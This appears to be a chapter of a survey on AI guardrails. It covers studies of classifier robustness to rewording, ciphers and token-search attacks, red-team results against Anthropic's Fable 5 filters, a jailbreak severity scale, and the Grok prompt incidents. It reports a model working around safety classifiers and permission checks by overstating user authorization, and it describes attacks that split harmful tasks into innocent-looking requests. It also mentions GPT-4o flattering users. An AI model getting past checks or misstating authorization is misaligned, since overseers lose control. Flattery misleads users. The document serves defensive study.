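In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how rewording requests affects 15 models, including 13 purpose-built guardrails. They used 100 plainly dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones, and reported misses and false alarms separately.

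The table shows results for two of the models. A request counts as missed if any tested variant got past the guardrail. The false-alarm ranges run from the variant with the fewest false alarms to the one with the most.

| Change to the request | Llama Guard 3 8B: harmful missed | Llama Guard 3 8B: harmless blocked | Granite Guardian 3 2B: harmful missed | Granite Guardian 3 2B: harmless blocked |
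|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Typing errors | 20% | 0–2% | 0% | 40–62% |
| Camouflaged keywords | 32% | 0–21% | 0% | 18–99% |
| Indirect wording | 32% | not tested | 3% | not tested |
| Ciphers | 100% | 0–48% | 43% | 29–100% |

Llama Guard 3 8B caught almost every plain request but missed about a third of those that used indirect wording. Indirect wording is the tested change closest to ordinary rewording, and Bassani and Sanchez wrote these versions by hand because automatic methods often altered the meaning. Granite Guardian 3 2B seems much more robust on harmful requests, but it also blocked at least 40% of harmless requests with typing errors, so it had apparently learned to treat odd-looking text as dangerous. The ciphers mostly tested whether a guardrail could read the request, and many models either passed or blocked nearly everything in a given cipher.

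Bassani and Sanchez also looked for signs that guardrails had seen known attacks in training. Granite Guardian 3 2B missed none of the dangerous requests placed in DeepInception, a published role-play template, but it also blocked every harmless request placed there. When the researchers rewrote the template while keeping its logic, the model missed 98% of the dangerous requests in at least one version. For Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, the share missed rose from 2% to 52%.

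This is stronger evidence of exposure in training than Young's gap, because the requests stayed the same and the harmless ones served as a control. It isn't proof, though, because misses rose for 14 of the 15 models, including some that had done badly on the original template, so the new one was probably harder regardless of training. Developers also have good reason to train on known attacks, and IBM reports doing so for Granite Guardian. But if a guardrail learns to recognize the template rather than the harm, testing it with the same template can overstate its robustness.

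An automated attack called GCG, which searches for a few extra tokens that change the guardrail's verdict, was even more effective. A single token was enough in 44.5% of cases on average, and with four tokens each guardrail missed 81% to 100% of requests. The search uses the guardrail's weights, which any attacker can download if the guardrail is public. The attacker would still have to get a harmful answer from the assistant, which this study didn't test.

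### Comparing the two studies

Both studies found that a guardrail can do well on familiar or plainly worded requests and badly on others. In both, a Granite Guardian model that looked robust also blocked many harmless prompts.

Llama Guard 3 8B, however, missed 1% of harmful requests in the Joint Research Centre's plain test and 78% in Young's. Most of Young's harmful prompts were known jailbreaks, while the Centre's were short and direct. That difference can't fully explain the gap, because Llama Guard missed only about 10% when Bassani and Sanchez put their requests into 84 public jailbreak templates. Young's classification instructions may not have suited the model, and some of the jailbreaks in that test may contain little besides a role-play frame, which gives a guardrail less harmful content to detect.

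That 10% is an average over the templates. Every request got past Llama Guard in at least one template, so the worst-case miss rate was 100%. Young used only single attempts. Both studies were limited to English, and Bassani and Sanchez warn that doing well on their 100 blunt requests doesn't mean a guardrail is robust.

Young also tested five models with seven templates that varied the instructions and answer format around the request. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across templates, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only about 1 point. Young takes this as a sign that Qwen3Guard understands harm, but the same model's accuracy fell the most on new prompts. This suggests that a guardrail can perform consistently across templates and still miss harmful requests worded in new ways.

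### Paraphrase and translation

Unlike the previous two studies, *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested plain paraphrase by itself, although it reworded the assistant's replies rather than users' requests. Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase each reply, filtered out versions that changed the meaning, and checked whether any remaining paraphrase flipped the guardrail's verdict.

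For Llama Guard 3 8B, paraphrasing flipped verdicts at an average rate of 44.5%, which matches the GCG figure only by coincidence. This is the unweighted average of the flip rates for three groups, not the share of all replies whose verdict flipped. The rate was 50% for replies the guardrail had confidently called unsafe, 83% for those it was unsure about and 0.25% for those it had confidently called safe.

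Translation mainly increased false alarms in HaloGuard 1.0, whose training data covers 46 languages. In a multilingual test, the smaller version wrongly flagged 22.1% of safe prompts in English, 68.5% in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. It missed 0.3% of harmful prompts in English, 5.8% in Indic languages and 8.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The larger version had only slightly fewer false alarms. HaloGuard's developers attribute the problem to limited training data in these languages, and more data could fix it.

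### Retraining on what got through

The usual reply to such results is that a developer can retrain a guardrail on whatever got past it. Pinneri and Louizos tried this without any new human labels. For each set of *n* paraphrases, they chose one target score, *p̂*, and trained the guardrail to reduce the average distance between its scores and the target:

loss = (1/*n*) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|

Here *p*ᵢ is the guardrail's estimate that paraphrase *i* is safe. Using the average score as the target made verdicts more consistent but pushed them towards "safe", and accuracy fell. The researchers instead chose the target based on how the scores were spread. They used the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases scored much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few scored much lower, and a slightly cautious 40th otherwise.

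The average flip rate for Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. The method trains an adapter, so it is easy to undo. The gains carried over less well to styles that weren't in the guardrail's training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. Llama Guard flipped fewer "unsafe" verdicts in these styles, but flips of confident "safe" verdicts rose from 6.5% to 10.0%.

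*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a newer guardrail meant to make retraining routine. It has 0.8 billion parameters and, like Anthropic's output classifier, scores the assistant's reply at every token. It doesn't generate text, so it can't start answering requests as Young's two guardrails did. It works alongside HaloGuard 1.0, which checks the prompt.

The two guards go through a seven-day cycle. For four days, an open group of people attacks an assistant protected by both. The developers then spend three days selecting successful attacks, assigning each to the guard that should have stopped it, and retraining. If the output guard was at fault, a curator marks where the harm begins in the reply and adds a safe reply to the same prompt, so that the guard learns to tell the two replies apart rather than to flag any reply to that prompt.

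Lenin and colleagues report no before-and-after results for these cycles, so how much a week of retraining helps has not yet been measured. *HaloGuard 1.0* had listed publishing a curve of such results as future work.

The developers do report results for a separate round of corrective training. The first version of the output guard had mostly learned to judge the prompt rather than the reply, because nearly all the harmful replies in its training data were harmful from the first token. Given a safe and a harmful reply to the same prompt, it classified both correctly only 13.9% of the time. The developers trained a copy on 106,043 new replies based on the guard's mistakes, then averaged the weights of the original and the copy. On six public tests, the average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912.

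Some of the mistakes that guided the new data came from those same six tests. The developers screened out copies and near-copies of the test items, but they were still correcting weaknesses found with the tests they used to measure the improvement, so the gain on new attacks could be smaller.

Some of their other attempts went badly. Relabelling 19,033 borderline replies as safe, without adding matching harmful ones, halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall (the share of harmful replies caught) by 17 points. In an earlier round, the corrected copy alone scored 69.1, worse than the original guard. The released version still misses 30.1% of harmful replies on WildGuardTest, one of the six tests, slightly more than before the correction.

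The corrective training took about an hour on two GPUs, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a weekly cycle. Distribution may be a bigger obstacle, because a public guardrail stays out of date wherever an operator hasn't installed the new version, whereas a company that hosts its own guardrail can replace it for everyone at once.

### Current accuracy and speed

The HaloGuard 2.0 report collects F1 scores for current public guardrails. They come from several teams' reports, so small differences mean little.

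| Guardrail | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 (4B) for prompts, 2.0 (0.8B) for replies | 92.1 | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral (3B) | 88.9 | 82.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.4 | 70.5 |

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares current guardrails under one set of conditions, using 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. The benchmarking company partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guardrails tested, but says it carried out the analysis independently. The benchmark averages F1 over the three datasets with equal weight and also reports how much harmful content each guardrail catches and how much safe content it allows. It doesn't reword any prompts, and the datasets date from 2023 and 2024, so a guardrail could have been trained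 on them.

Artificial Analysis measures delay by sending 450 prompts one at a time and timing each complete verdict. Lenin and colleagues instead report 0.37 milliseconds per token for HaloGuard 2.0 when it checks 64 replies at once on one H100 GPU. That figure is each reply's share of the GPU's time, since each step takes 23.7 milliseconds for all 64 replies together. Checking a single reply is hardly faster, at 22.2 milliseconds per token. The guard works while the assistant writes the next token, so it slows the reply only if its step takes longer than the assistant's.

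## Claude Fable 5: one set of weights, changing safeguards

Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and changed three of its safeguards over the next two months. The company replaced a hidden limit on AI development work with a visible one, tightened a cybersecurity filter after outside researchers got past it, and loosened a filter that had been blocking almost every biology question. Anthropic hasn't reported retraining the model for any of these changes, so the case gives some idea of how fast a company can adjust the safeguards around a finished model and how much outsiders can check.

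### Two products from one model

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5, with the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, some of which Mythos 5 lacks. At launch, only members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted partners that defend critical software, could use Mythos 5.

The extra safeguards are classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and the development of frontier AI. The cybersecurity filter is a probe followed by a larger classifier, like the latest Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic weighted the filter's training data toward long tasks in which the model uses tools, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

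In Claude's apps, a blocked request goes to the latest Opus model, which at launch was the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice naming the model that answered. Through the API, a blocked request fails by default and the response includes a category for the refusal, as Anthropic (2026) explains in the same card.

Fallback makes a false block less disruptive, which is part of why Anthropic could launch with such broad filters. It also makes the safety of a blocked request depend on Opus 4.8, which has its own refusal training and weaker cyber safeguards.

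Sharing the weights also makes testing easier. Anthropic measured what the model could do by running Mythos 5 with safeguards off. In one test, models had to write working programs that exploit flaws in Firefox. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so the filter has to block a strong capability.

Anthropic then checked whether the filter withheld it. ExploitBench, a similar test, uses flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done some of the work by then. The task was not disguised in these runs. Because the classifiers triggered consistently, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8 and published no separate capability results.

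A standard refusal test would have missed most of this. On harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, Fable 5 declined 0.01% through the API and Mythos 5 declined 0.03%, although Fable 5 had launched with nearly all biology questions blocked. The test counts prompts the model declined to engage with, so it may not count those the fallback model answered. The prompts may also include few biology questions. Either way, a developer who uses fallback needs to report both the fallback rate and the over-refusal rate.

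The weights still contain everything the filter blocks. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biology abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A filter on Anthropic's servers would not restrict a stolen copy.

### Attacks on the cyber filter before release

Anthropic said it wanted the cyber filter's classifiers to hold up for several days against continuous attack by top experts, though it didn't expect the filter to be unbreakable. To test this, it wrote offensive tasks, such as creating ransomware (which locks a victim's files for payment) or breaking into a target system. It made them easy enough that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them, so a failure would probably mean that the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked the ability.

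Several groups attacked the system, mostly using these tasks. Some attacked Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, with nearly the same safeguards in place.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some multi-step tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on one task each |
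| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another method | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No success |
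| An unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks on single questions | No harmful request answered |

Anthropic ran the automated attacker on several models, so it gives the best comparison between them. It completed 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, compared with 5% with Fable 5. After a block, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, which participants in the bounties couldn't do.

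The unnamed partner tried a fixed list of 30 known jailbreaks, and none worked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a working jailbreak within hours. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the institute's experts could develop new attacks as they learned how the filter behaved. The public guardrail models showed a similar pattern.

The institute's jailbreak got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and later sometimes to take several harmful steps in a row, but it didn't work reliably on long tasks. The institute was still improving the attack when Fable 5 came out. It also warned against judging the safeguards' robustness by the hours it had spent, since it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

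The bounties are weaker evidence than their totals suggest. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and strict identity checks kept the private bounty small. The public bounty had far more attempts, but they were on Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic had to train a separate probe. An attack that fails against that probe might succeed against Fable 5's. Anthropic concluded from all the tests that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The evidence supports this fairly well for complete, long attacks, but the institute's result doesn't support it for single questions.

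### The limits that users couldn't see

Anthropic also wanted to stop Fable 5 from helping other companies build frontier models, because it was concerned about speeding up developers whose systems might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban mostly restrains people who follow rules. The limits on Fable 5's help covered a narrow set of subjects, such as AI chip design and the software for training a model across many machines.

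At first, Anthropic kept these limits hidden. It wrote in the original *System Card* that they would reduce Claude's effectiveness on such requests and that, unlike the other safeguards, they "will not be visible to the user". Its examples of the methods were modifying the prompt, steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which usually means training an adapter. It didn't specify which method it used for which requests.

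The published description leaves open whether Anthropic used an adapter. If it did, Fable 5 wasn't running on quite the same weights as Mythos 5 on some requests. This would also be a rare example of a company using a small change in weights to limit a commercial model.

Users had no practical way to test the hidden limits, because the only sign of one was a worse answer, and models give poor answers for many other reasons. Someone who gets a refusal or a fallback notice can count it, reword the request and see whether the result changes.

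Suppose the limit reduced the success rate on a programming task from 60% to 50%. A tester would need about 385 attempts with the limit and 385 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. But ordinary users had no version without the limit, and few people had access to Mythos 5, which might have served as a comparison. A tester could have compared requests inside and outside the restricted subjects, but the two sets would also differ in difficulty.

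This is the main objection to hiding such a limit. A paying user could get deliberately weakened answers and blame the model, or their own code. A researcher measuring the model's ability at AI development would get a misleadingly low result. False blocks would also be harder for Anthropic to fix, because the people affected wouldn't know to report them. Once users know that a company secretly weakens answers on some subjects, they have reason to suspect it whenever an answer is poor.

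One argument for a hidden limit is that, like silent self-assessment, it gives evaders no feedback on which wording failed. But self-assessment leaves the answer unchanged, so a false alarm does the user no direct harm, while a hidden limit makes the answer worse and conceals the reason.

The hidden version lasted about two days. On June 11, Anthropic replaced it with a classifier that triggers the same visible fallback as the others, and revised the card to match. Anthropic could do this quickly because none of the three methods requires retraining to undo. The revised card still includes a section on concerns the hidden version had raised about the model's welfare.

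The new classifier may be easier to evade than the hidden limit was, since users now learn when it triggers. But they can also measure how often it blocks legitimate machine-learning work, and so check whether it leaves the vast majority of AI development and research unaffected, as Anthropic expects.

### Export controls and a fast fix

On June 12, the US government put export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

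The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it listed, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, which would mean the technique gave an attacker nothing new.

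But a jailbreak may be able to produce more than one report shows. The UK AI Security Institute had extended its own jailbreak from single questions to multi-step tasks in only two days. Anthropic says the Amazon technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its published comparison covers only what was in the report. To judge the technique fully, testers would have to try it on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do.

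Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behavior Amazon had described. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, less than three weeks after the order.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which shows that a company can quickly fix a known weakness by retraining a filter. Anthropic didn't report how many prompts it tested or give a figure for reworded versions of the technique. Bassani and Sanchez's results with a rewritten role-play template are a reason for caution about such versions.

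In a better test, people who hadn't seen the classifier's training data would rewrite the technique in many ways, and the testers would report what share of those versions the filter blocked. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the center agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but neither Anthropic nor the center has published numbers from those tests.

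Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it didn't estimate how many. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), many users were convinced in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. The model hadn't changed, but an outside benchmarking firm found after a day that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

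Outsiders could work this out because API responses record when a fallback happens. The same complaint would have been very hard to investigate under the hidden limits of June 9.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of its handling of the Amazon report depends on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block requests that don't look clearly safe, even if they are probably harmless. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

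The margin makes it harder to get a harmful request past the filter by rewording it. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 by how harmful they look, and every truly harmful request scores at least 80 in its plain wording. A filter that blocks everything from 80 up catches all of these, but an attacker who can lower a score by a few points will get some of them through. If the filter blocks everything from 50 up, the attacker has to lower the score by more than 30 points, but the filter also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 79.

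The margin also affects how serious a jailbreak is. If someone rewords a request that scores 55 and gets it past the filter, the filter has missed a request it was set to block, but the answer probably does little harm. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this category. It considers a jailbreak that unlocks one harmful behavior more serious, and a universal jailbreak the most serious.

In a later post, Anthropic set out what the cyber classifiers should do with four categories of request.

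| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
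| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, studying past vulnerabilities | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A published policy like this makes outside testing easier because testers can write requests for each category and compare the results with what Anthropic intended. Without it, nobody outside the company could tell whether a blocked penetration test was a mistake or intended.

The low-risk category is the hardest to test because blocking and allowing can both be correct. The right response to the same request can also change over time. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, but not those that only the best experts could. As other models improve, more vulnerabilities become permissible for Fable 5 to find.

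### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute over the Amazon report also showed that developers and governments had no common way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic had published a draft severity scale by early July and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

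The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
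- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The reviewers add up the scores and convert the total to a level. They can raise that level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

That rule would probably favor Anthropic in the Amazon case. If every other model tested could write the same code, the capability gain was zero, and the technique would rate CJS-0 no matter how easy it was to find or use. The rule is sensible as a measure of harm. But Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute over its own product, and a government might reasonably want to know what else the technique could get the model to do before accepting that rating.

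Ratings can also go out of date. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The scale doesn't measure a filter's accuracy. A filter could miss thousands of requests it was supposed to block, and none of the misses would count as a severe jailbreak if weaker models would answer all of those requests. Developers therefore still need miss rates to check whether the filter follows its policy.

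The scale is more useful for deciding how fast to act. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to damage power grids, Anthropic says it will start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### Loosening the biology filter

Anthropic's next change went in the opposite direction. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the range of blocked questions sometimes comically broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people who had no interest in biology.

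On August 7, Anthropic released a new version of the classifier. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They had also asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the constitution, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85%.

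Fable 5 can now answer more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and help doctors more with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, which is now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

An 85% drop in fallbacks could come from fewer false blocks, more missed harmful requests, or both, so mistakes may not have fallen by 85%. Suppose the old filter sent 1,000 requests to the fallback model, 900 of them harmless and 100 that it was right to stop. After the update, it would send 150. If those still included all 100 correct blocks, false blocks would have fallen from 900 to 50, a drop of 94%. But if the 150 were 100 false blocks and 50 correct ones, the filter would now miss half of what it used to catch.

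Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. It didn't publish how often the classifier misses such requests, before or after the change, or any test of whether a blocked question gets through when reworded as an everyday health question. Such rewording is an obvious risk when a filter starts to allow everyday health questions. Anthropic also notes that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

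Loosening the biology filter took longer than tightening the cyber filter had. A developer mainly needs examples of a known technique to block it, but letting through a large class of harmless questions requires finding the boundary between them and the harmful ones, then checking that attackers can't exploit the looser filter.

If the new version had turned out to be too permissive, Anthropic could have restored the old classifier and accepted the false blocks again.

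### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has since replaced the model twice, each time releasing a Fable and a Mythos version with shared weights. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, kept Fable 5's biology safeguards but changed the cyber policy, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from.

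The new cyber filter has a wide safety margin, but it blocks harmless work less often than Fable 5's filter did at launch. It still blocks more than the filter on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Fable 5.1 resisted an updated version of Anthropic's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did, so reducing false blocks doesn't seem to have made the filter much easier to bypass.

The shared weights also make it possible to measure how much the safeguards lower performance. Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one table, and paddo points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. The difference came from cyber safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A refusal test made up of questions would have missed this drop, because it arises partway through long tasks.

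Outside testers again found no universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing and sent over 6,500 requests. It reported 11 possible jailbreaks, one of which turned out to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the overall goal. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, but only after a less capable model supplied the critical parts.

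Rewording is only part of the problem, because each request was acceptable under Anthropic's policy and a filter that judged every one correctly would still have let them all through. The safeguards blocked the testers' requests when they stated the goal. To catch a task split into separate requests, a developer would have to connect them across conversations, and even then wouldn't see what the user did with another company's model.

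Anthropic argues that the less capable models could probably have produced similar results unaided. It has found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but to count as critical, a jailbreak must be easy to find, easy to use and universal, and the model must give attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

The model's own refusals became slightly less reliable between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic tests these with single harmful requests on many subjects, without the production classifiers. Through the API with no system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. With the consumer app's system prompt, the two models were almost equal, at 99.53% and 99.54%. The prompt made up for the weaker refusals, but API developers have to write similar instructions to get that benefit.

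While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also found a few cases in which the model itself worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and some related cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Most filter tests assume that only the user is trying to get past the filter.

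Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference between them is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations can apply for Mythos through two verification programs, one for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity, which Anthropic had recently expanded (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

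Verification addresses a problem that better classifiers can't solve alone. A security professional and a criminal can send the same request to test a break-in method, differing only in who they are and whether the system's owner has given permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation has to rely on the user's claims about identity and permission, whereas a verification program can check them before granting access.

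## Grok and GPT-4o: undoing a prompt and undoing a model update

Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters by choice, but in 2025 two other companies had to undo changes quickly because their chatbots were behaving badly in public. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice had trouble with the instructions it gave Grok, which answers posts on the social network X. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users.

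Neither company was trying to change what its chatbot would refuse. But refusals also depend on instructions and weights, so a developer can undo a bad change in how a chatbot refuses by reverting the prompt or the model update.

### One unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorization. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The change affected replies to unrelated questions. When someone asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary, it started discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

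These replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI took more than a day to explain what had happened.

Because a prompt is only text, it is quick to fix, but one person can also quickly break it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made this edit got around xAI's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

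The company then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders investigate a model's strange behavior. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI hadn't clarified whether the May 14 edit was responsible. Anyone with the exact prompt and access to the same model could check by asking about the death toll with and without the added instruction.

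### Old instructions return

Grok's second failure came less than two months later, after a code update rather than a rewrite of the prompt. A Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some of the code that prepares requests for the Grok bot and accidentally added a set of old instructions it had stopped using.

The next morning, xAI's staff noticed that Grok was posting antisemitic comments and had started calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., just over 16 hours after the update. The underlying model hadn't changed, and xAI said no other service using its models was affected.

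The old text contained 11 instructions. xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the text to see whether the behavior changed, and blamed three of the instructions. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The other two, mostly about style, told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of responding responsibly or refusing.

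So instructions about style had weakened Grok's refusals, and a reviewer who read them beforehand might well have approved them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still just predicting the next word (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Reading a prompt therefore can't replace testing it, and the same is true of a classifier's constitution.

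A useful test would put the same request in a friendly thread and in a hateful one. A paraphrase test would miss the problem because it changes the wording of the request and not the thread around it. xAI says it normally tests Grok's prompt against the range of personas found on X, but it didn't explain why those tests failed to catch the problem with the July update.

xAI also didn't publish the results of its ablations. With 11 instructions there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible combinations, and outsiders can't tell whether any of the three lines would have caused the behavior alone.

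Another prompt change makes the cause harder to identify. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI removed that line on July 8, according to NPR. For part of those 16 hours, Grok may therefore have had two instructions about political correctness, one public and one hidden. xAI blamed only the hidden instructions. The timing fits that explanation, since the public line had been there since the weekend, but the two could also have had a combined effect.

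Publishing the prompts didn't expose the hidden set. The programmer Simon Willison found that the line about offending people was not in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating them by hand, and Willison argued that they should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

Even automatic publication could miss text that other code adds later. A safer check would record everything that reaches the model and compare it with the approved version. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats were a similar failure, because the approved safeguard existed but wasn't applied to them.

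### Why the July fix took longer

xAI deleted the old instructions and restructured the code around them. It then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, to check that they no longer did. It also said it had added monitoring and more steps before each release.

Deleting the text was easy, but xAI had to find it first. A company can avoid that delay if it can restore the whole system, including the code, to the previous evening's version and look for the cause afterwards. xAI didn't mention trying this. It chose the next best option, turning the bot off, which stopped the harm but also every useful answer.

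Removing the faulty instructions also didn't remove what Grok had already posted, which stayed on the web where another model could find it. xAI later found that when someone asked its newer model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model searched the web and could turn up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The company said it had "tweaked the prompts" to deal with this (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### An update that made GPT-4o flatter people

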